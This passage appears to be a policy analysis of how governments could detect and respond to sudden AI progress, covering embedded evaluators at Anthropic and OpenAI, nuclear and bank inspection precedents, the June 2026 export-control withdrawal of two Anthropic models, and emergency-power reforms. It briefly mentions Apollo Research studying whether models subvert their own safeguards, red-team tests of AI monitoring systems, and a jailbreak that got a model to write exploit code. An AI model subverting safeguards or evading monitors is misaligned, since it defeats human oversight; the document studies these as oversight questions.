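| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 across all its work (2025) | It can require access | Evaluations, fines, and restriction or withdrawal of a model |

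Kornbluh, who campaigns for stronger regulation, contrasts CAISSI's budget with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA handles thousands of products and CAISSI handles a few dozen models at most. METR, a private nonprofit, is a better comparison. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times CAISSI's annual budget. That money may have to last several years, but a nonprofit can evidently raise far more for this work than the US government has chosen to spend.

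The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump created another body, a "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force can quickly get agencies talking to each other, and intelligence agencies have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, which a small civilian centre lacks. But a task force can't test a model unless one of its member agencies employs people who know how.

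### What resident inspectors see, and what they miss

Other industries have had government staff on site for decades. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. Nuclear power is in some ways a closer precedent.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A site usually has at least two. Federal rules entitle them to rent-free offices and the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and forbid staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally can't stay at one plant for more than seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

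An evaluator inside an AI company could easily see signs of a serious problem and not recognise them, since nobody yet has much experience of which odd results matter. Inspectors made this mistake at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had been going on for years with inspectors on site. They had all the access they needed, but GAO concluded in 2004 that they had come across signs of the leak without recognising how serious they were.

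Banks have had far more supervisors, but the results are not obviously better. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank at least $6.2 billion. The agency normally rotates the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for the bank for a year after they leave the agency. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that JPMorgan had left figures on the London trades out of its routine reports, and that the examiners had failed to notice and had tolerated the bank's resistance to their requests for data.

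The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 bears more directly on fast progress. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how the bank's weaknesses were growing and, when they did find problems, did not make it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Its supervisors fell behind even though they had legal powers and access to its records. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, AI evaluators would have to keep up with change considerably faster than the bank's growth.

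These cases suggest that a government should not count on spotting a danger merely because it has people on site. They don't show that permanent presence is useless, because investigators write long reports about failures but not about the times an inspector spots a faulty valve and the plant replaces it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's team at Anthropic has six people, who work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and to state whether a finding depends heavily on the missing material. Readers of METR's November assessment could therefore at least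 tell how much Anthropic had removed.

OpenAI chose four organisations, each with a narrower job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They are studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards.
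- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models during training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

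A nuclear inspector would not accept several of OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

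In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI treat the present arrangement as a pilot and intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

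| Arrangement | People on site | Access | What the public learns | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Usually at least two per plant | Equal to an employee's, by law | The regulator publishes most inspection reports | The government |
| Examiners at JPMorgan (2012) | About 65 | Broad access to records, by law | Very little, because findings are confidential | The government |
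| METR at Anthropic | Six | Employee-like, by agreement | METR's conclusions, with some evidence redacted | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six, for four months | Selected models, data and staff | Two reports, with redactions | OpenAI, or the end of the pilot |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A small team, for six weeks | A few models and selected tests | One report, covering released models only | OpenAI, or the end of the pilot |

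Private evaluators can tell the public more than US bank examiners can, which is an advantage. Bank examiners must keep almost everything they find confidential, whereas METR reported publicly within days of finishing its study that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. A government body with METR's access but a bank examiner's secrecy rules might have told only a few officials.

Publication can still come too late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much less for evidence that progress is speeding up, which the company can't fix and a government would want immediately. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public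 report at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns in between. The four-month and six-week pilots at OpenAI fall some way short of this.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about the pace of progress. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. A government testing body could copy this fairly easily, and it would fix the main weakness of a 30-day window before release, which is its dependence on product launches.

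### Rehearsals

Staff and access speed up a government's response only if people know what to do with a warning. The government has to decide in advance which official receives the warning, what evidence that official needs, and who can approve an order on a weekend.

Governments can practise with strategy games such as *Intelligence Rising*, in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies and respond to each other as the technology advances. In 2024, facilitators who had run 43 sessions reported that races between players were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and that unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game. These are impressions from people who knew the game's rules well, so they are weak evidence about how AI will develop, though somewhat better evidence about how people behave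 when they have to decide quickly.

Players in games like this mostly practice making decisions, because the facilitator tells them what has happened. In reality, finding that out could take months. Companies have begun to practice detection by inviting outsiders to attack their monitoring systems. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to the companies, and each took only one or two people a few weeks.

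A government could test itself in the same way. It could invent figures that imply a sudden acceleration in AI progress, slip them into the data its testing body receives, and record how many days pass before an analyst notices, a senior official hears about it and a draft order exists. Most agencies currently lack a measured response time, so they can only guess whether they could carry out a plan to respond within two weeks.

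### Where standing capacity fails

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The same applies to a government body that can measure a danger but cannot order anyone to act. The British institute could discover a jump in AI capabilities before anyone else in Europe and would then have to persuade a minister, a company or a foreign government to respond.

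Information can have some effect by itself. METR's November findings quickly led to calls for new legislation. But a legislature can insist on little without legal powers over the company, as a dispute in London shows. On 4 December, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and technology committee, wrote that Anthropic had declined to hand over the unredacted report, for the same reason it had given for the redactions (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He accepted that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping it from the public and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The UK government runs one of the world's leading AI testing bodies, yet its parliament was emailing Anthropic's UK office to ask for the best existing evidence on the pace of AI progress.

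Evaluators depend on the same goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a real check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also suspects that such an arrangement could help a company avoid proper regulation, since the company can point to its evaluators when legislators propose something stronger.

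Gyges is right that companies can revoke this access, and they would be most tempted to do so when the findings were most alarming. But a public withdrawal would be a warning, and the evaluators have tried to make smaller refusals visible too. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The risk of publicity gives companies some reason to cooperate, though less than a legal duty would. Some bills now before Congress would create such a duty.

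Capture is harder to deal with. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy, promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and is funded by donations, although it accepts free access and computing from the companies it assesses.

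Rotation, the traditional remedy, has greater drawbacks in AI than in nuclear power. An inspector who moves from one pressurised-water reactor to another can use most of what they learned at the first. When an evaluator leaves an AI company, their knowledge of its internal tools goes with them. Few outsiders have that knowledge, and few people are qualified to take over. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two, and temporarily barring them from jobs at the companies they evaluated, would probably still be worthwhile, though the job restriction would deter some good candidates.

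Those candidates are already expensive. Most US federal salaries were capped at just under $200,000 in 2025, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that. If a government placed six evaluators at each of five companies, and each evaluator cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $12 million, excluding computing. That is more than CAISSI's entire budget but a tiny share of public spending, so political will and pay rules are bigger obstacles than cost. The British institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which shows that some researchers will accept lower pay for this work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could also fund outside organisations to do the measuring, which would avoid civil-service pay limits but leave less expertise inside government.

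More money would not have protected CAISSI from its recent upheavals. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would become the centre's director. Fall had resigned by July, after three months in the job, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

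A White House official blamed coordination problems, and one argument for the move is that a testing team reporting directly to the president's advisers could shorten the decision stage of a response. Standing capacity does not otherwise shorten that stage. But the advisers could also suppress an inconvenient finding, and outsiders can't judge the centre's work if it publishes nothing.

Kornbluh proposes that Congress give a testing body a fixed legal mandate and its own source of funding. This would protect the body less than it once would have, because, as Kornbluh notes, the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Having several bodies that can do the same job may be a more dependable protection. If CAISI stopped working, the British institute, the EU AI Office and nonprofits such as METR could still detect an acceleration, provided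 that companies kept giving them access and each body had enough staff of its own. At present METR's staff support both the British and the European bodies, so some of this apparent redundancy depends on the same small group of people.

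## Which emergency powers could governments use after a sudden jump?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, within hours. The Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and lifted the controls 18 days later. So a government can act against a public model far faster than it can write a rule. It would have much more trouble responding to a jump in a model used only inside a company, because no US law clearly lets officials stop a company from using its own model for its own research.

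### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the order was triggered by a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code that demonstrated how to exploit them.

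| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government access to new models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm and has about 90 minutes to comply |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, ask the department for its evidence |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
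| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept it.

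Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends these letters to tell companies privately that they need a licence for particular exports, such as chip-making equipment for certain Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

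The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that giving remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Such a case is hard to win, because the 2018 statute exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Challengers mostly have to show that the department went beyond the statute or the Constitution.

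Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain in the letter what the models could do for those users. Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

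If they were right, the order protected very little, since an attacker could switch to another model. The House members raised this possibility in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), where they asked whether the capability was unique to any one model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could not check either account without the government's evidence.

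Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's AI testing centre did the evaluation, not the export control bureau. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

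To get the controls lifted, Anthropic committed to detecting and fixing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. It also promised the government computing power for joint research and pre-release access to its frontier models. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and the testing centre checked the safeguards and agreed they were very strong. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the department set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

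### A voluntary framework with an order behind it

The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary 30-day access before release and states that it does not create a mandatory licence for new models. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Ten days later the Commerce Department used the export control statute. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary route.

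OpenAI followed it. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Fortune (2026). RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

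Some critics accept that the government needs a power like this but object to how it used this one. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic, which had sought limits on military use of Claude. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggest that the concern about hacking was at least partly sincere, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government. Anthropic's earlier refusal to pause may explain why it received an order while OpenAI received a request, but nobody can rule out retaliation when the government publishes no criteria.

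### What the order could reach

In the earlier example, the fast response allowed a month for the decision, legal process and compliance. In June, the legal process was a single letter, and compliance took an evening. This speed depended on the models running on computers that Anthropic controlled, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

The department also moved quickly because it acted on an outside company's warning, without review by other agencies and without giving Anthropic a chance to answer the evidence. Temporary withdrawal is a reasonable tool when the evidence is uncertain, because a mistake is fairly easy to correct by switching the model back on. But in this case the correction took 18 days, and customers who depended on the models were neither warned nor consulted.

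Within Anthropic, the order restricted only foreign employees, who lost access to both models. Two weeks later the department let them use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Fable 5 stayed restricted. American employees could keep using both models, and the published accounts mention no limit on training or automated research. Running a model on American chips for American staff is not an export. AI agents have no nationality, so this type of control restricts less of a company's research as more of it becomes automated.

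### Testing other powers against a jump inside a company

Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model can do research in a week that used to take its staff two months, and sets thousands of copies to work on the next model. A government that heard about this would want to know what the model could do, and might also want the work to stop until the company had better safeguards.

| Power | Who decides, and on what grounds | How long it lasts | Who can review it | Reach inside the company |
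|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The Commerce Department, if it sees a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Until the department lifts it | Courts, on narrow grounds | Foreign employees |
| US National Emergencies Act | The president; the Act does not define an emergency | One year, renewable by the president | Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto the vote | None by itself |
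| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president, who has to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | As long as the declared emergency | Congress, as above; courts, on the limits of the statute | Dealings that involve a foreign interest |
| US Defense Production Act | The president, if an order serves national defence | Until withdrawn, while the Act is in force | Courts, on the limits of the statute | Strong for information, doubtful for a halt |
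| EU AI Act | The Commission, if a measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts | Doubtful for a model the company has not released |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, if an emergency threatens serious damage and the need is urgent | 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations | Parliament and the courts | Broad, but only in the UK |

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act unlocks powers in other statutes but does not directly affect AI companies. The Brennan Center counts more than 130 such powers, including some over communications, bank accounts and transport. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) describes the system. Congress wrote none of the well-known powers with AI research in mind, so a president would have to interpret one broadly to cover it. Only the president can make the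 declaration. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) notes that Senator Sanders' declaration in December 2026 had no legal effect.

IEEPA is the most used of the unlocked powers and the basis of most American sanctions. It lets the president block or forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could use it to stop an American company from renting its model to a foreign laboratory or taking foreign money. IEEPA fits the imagined case badly, because the threat comes from an American company's own computers. The Supreme Court also held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which showed that it will enforce the statute's limits.

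The Defense Production Act is better for finding out what is happening. Congress wrote it for industrial mobilisation, and it lets the president make companies fill defence orders first and demand information about what industry can produce. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs and safety tests, including for models not yet released. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that this went beyond the Act's text and history. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president might try to take computing power away from a dangerous project by using the Act's power to allocate scarce facilities, but that would require a much broader reading of the Act than Biden's.

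The EU's AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a specific risk, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can demand safeguards. It normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This process is slower than an American letter, but the Commission has to give reasons, and the company knows in advance roughly what those reasons could be.

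All three measures concern a model on the European market. Before using them against the imagined company, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied. The company could reply that it had built the model solely for scientific research and development, which the Act exempts. Even if the Commission won that argument, a recall in Europe would not stop the model from running in an American data centre.

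The British power is the broadest. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. They can act before the emergency happens if it is imminent. The regulations can forbid specified activities and requisition property, so ministers could use them to order a company to stop a training run or shut down a data centre. Ministers must show that existing law is too slow or too weak, and the regulations must be proportionate. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

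Ministers have been very reluctant to use this power and did not use it even during COVID-19. A court might also doubt that a set of test results amounts to an imminent emergency. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, which may not deter a company that thinks it is about to build a much more powerful model before its competitors. Most of the largest training runs happen in the United States, where British regulations have no force.

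The government with the broadest power over internal research has few of the relevant data centres on its territory. The American government could probably use the Defense Production Act to learn about the imagined model, but to stop the research it would need a strained reading of an old statute or the company's cooperation. Several bills before Congress would give it clearer powers. Persuasion might work, as it did with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI only had to delay a launch, whereas a company that stopped using its best model for research would lose ground to its rivals every week.

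### How regulators ground an aircraft

Aviation regulators have used emergency orders for decades. US law lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue an order immediately, without notice, when an emergency affects air safety. The FAA must then start a proceeding on the matter at once, and anyone with a substantial interest can ask an appeals court to review the order.

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA initially found no basis for an order, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March after satellite data and debris from the site linked the crash to an earlier one in Indonesia. In August 2020 the agency proposed its conditions for lifting the order and then took public comments. It let the aircraft fly again on 18 November, 20 months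 after the grounding. Operators first had to install new software, change some wiring and retrain their pilots.

The FAA's response was much closer to adaptive regulation than the June letter was. The FAA acted before the evidence was complete, then used an ordinary public process to decide what a safe aircraft would require. Boeing's competitors and customers could read the conditions. Anthropic and the department agreed on theirs in private, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid a similar order. Having several independent regulators also helped, because China and Europe had the authority and technical staff to act when the FAA hesitated.

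The FAA had responded less forcefully to the first crash, which killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. Within ten days, it ordered airlines to give pilots clearer instructions for the fault. In December, its own analysts estimated that without a proper fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Although the agency had the power, the staff and a written forecast, it grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, four and a half months after the first.

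An AI regulator would face the harder version of that decision, since a jump may produce alarming test results without an accident. Grounding also works better for aircraft than for AI, because a defect is usually confined to one type of aircraft and a parked aircraft cannot crash. If a government stops one AI company, competitors may reach the same capability a few months later, and thieves can still steal the weights of a model that nobody is running. An emergency order therefore has to cover every company with a comparable model, and usually has to require better security as well as a pause.

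### Emergencies that never end

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of AI catastrophes could lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency has occurred. This objection is awkward for anyone preparing for a jump, because the purpose of preparing is to act before the harm. Officials who have to wait for a disaster may act too late, but if a forecast is enough to invoke emergency powers, they can always find one to justify it.

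For years, US national emergency declarations outside IEEPA were rare and followed sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) says this pattern ended in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. He said at the time, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

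Emergencies also tend to persist. The Brennan Center counted 51 in force on 5 November 2026, and the oldest, concerning Iran, has lasted 47 years. Legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many of these emergency powers "near-blank checks" in an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

Abuse of emergency powers over AI could be hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to the best models before an election, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor. It has no evidence that either has happened, but a secret list of trusted partners would make both possible and keep outsiders from finding out.

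Other scholars think governments should use emergency powers more widely, but under tighter rules. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend a framework, which they call restrictive and non-partisan, for extending these powers to modern emergencies. Their argument has some merit, because a government that lacks a suitable power may use an unsuitable one. In June, one government used a power meant for foreign military intelligence on a chatbot's American customers. A statute written for AI emergencies could have provided a power that was both stronger and easier to challenge.

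### Expiry dates, courts and votes

Most reformers want emergency declarations to end unless Congress approves them, but they differ mainly on the deadline. Somin and Braver propose 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. The Cato Institute proposes about 20 days, with yearly votes after that, and the Brennan Center proposes 30. For IEEPA, Somin suggests 30 or 60 days and Cato 90. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so only the 10-to-14-day limit would have forced a vote before the department lifted it.

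None of these reforms would have applied, because the Commerce Department acted under a permanent export control statute, which does not require a declared emergency. Congress could pass them all without changing the only power that a government has used to shut down an AI model. The Center for American Progress avoids this gap by proposing disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any order that restricts a model, whatever the order's legal basis.

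An expiry date also has to leave time for something permanent to replace the order. In the earlier example, an ordinary American rule took 22.5 months with a standing technical team. A power that lapsed every 30 days, like the British one, would need about 22 renewals to last that long, while under Cato's yearly votes it would need two. Frequent renewal is less of a problem in Britain because Parliament can legislate quickly when it wants to. It passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020.

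A narrow order would do less damage if it turned out to be a mistake. The June letter covered every foreign national and, in practice, every customer, including organisations using the models to defend critical infrastructure. The department restored some of those defenders' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. A better order would have named the dangerous use, exempted defenders from the start, and applied to any model capable of that use. If the jump happened inside a company, an order might stop the model from working on its successor but let staff keep testing it.

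Court review doesn't have to slow the government down, because a judge can examine an order after it takes effect. A company could have the right to see the evidence and to get a hearing within, say, a week. The hearing could be private if the evidence would help attackers. Judges know little about AI, so they would probably defer to officials on how dangerous a model is. They could still check that the evidence existed before the order, and that it concerned the model and not the company's politics.

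Requiring a vote in Congress may be the hardest safeguard to obtain, because a president can veto a law that limits presidential power. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end national emergencies after 30 days without congressional approval, passed through House and Senate committees in December 2024 with only one vote against. Schmidt notes in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that nobody had reintroduced it in the following Congress. Legislators have occasionally taken a power back. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* points out that they ended the COVID-19 national emergency in 2023 despite President Biden's opposition. Biden signed the resolution three years after the emergency began.

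## Can laws set their own triggers in advance?

An emergency order depends on an official deciding, in the middle of a crisis, that something has to stop. A legislature can make much of that decision in advance by writing the response into law and naming an event, the trigger, that will bring it into force.

American unemployment insurance has used triggers since 1970. Under the current formula, jobless workers in a state automatically qualify for extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. Nobody has to declare a recession or pass a bill. But after two years of high unemployment, the share is no longer far enough above its past average, so the extra benefits can end while jobs are still scarce. In December 2010, Congress had to let states use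 the previous three years for the comparison instead.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany wants legislators to write AI laws with triggers set in advance. One set of policies would take effect if AI caused job losses and another if it created jobs. Duties on developers would grow as their models became more powerful.

### What a trigger removes from the response time

The three-year response in the earlier example included 3 months for a decision and 12 for the legal process. With a trigger, the legislature does that work before the event, so the response takes 21 months instead of 36. Somebody still has to detect the change and confirm that it meets the trigger's condition. Companies still have to comply, although they can prepare once they know what the rule will require.

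| Route | Response time without a standing team | Response time with one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 36 months | 22.5 months |
| Trigger | 21 months | 7.5 months |
| Trigger, with companies ready to comply within a month | 16 months | 2.5 months |

The last row matches the emergency order in the earlier example, but here the public has had a chance to comment and the companies know their duties. The figures slightly overstate the analysis needed, since officials no longer have to work out what to do, and understate the risk of lawsuits, because a company could go to court over whether the trigger condition was met.

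The compute thresholds in current AI laws are already simple triggers. A developer that crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the Commission. Compute is easy to count, which leaves little room for dispute, but it becomes a less reliable guide to capability each year. A trigger based on capability or the pace of research would be more informative but harder to measure and easier to dispute, as the AI companies have found.

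### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted triggers before legislators did, in the form of if-then commitments. These are promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help from it. Anthropic published its first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed.

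Skladany welcomes these promises but considers them insufficient. They bind only the companies that make them, they carry no penalties, and each company decides privately how much safety is enough. A company can also withdraw them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

Skladany proposes statutes that combine triggers with sliding scales, which tighten a duty gradually as some measure rises. If legislators worried that AI systems would learn to manipulate people, a trigger could ban developers from training models on research into human behavioural weaknesses once models reached a chosen benchmark score. A sliding scale would ban more of that material as scores rose. Skladany argues that either version would give companies more certainty than they have now, and that legislators could pass such laws with few provisions taking effect immediately.

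The proposal is much less specific about which benchmark to use, and that is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research shows what can go wrong. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
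2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

This wording has strengths that may be easy to miss. "Expects" lets the company act on a forecast, and "plausibly" means that only weak evidence is needed on the hardest question, what caused the speed-up. The wording also covers research that speeds up while people are still involved, a case METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February judgement had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

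In August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, found that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Brinsa adds that in the private version, which was less certain, Anthropic thought its central estimate of a speedup of just under two times was more likely to be too high than too low.

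In November, METR thought that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. This is consistent, because an early warning is supposed to arrive while the risk is still low. Around the same time, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thinks the company had already met it.

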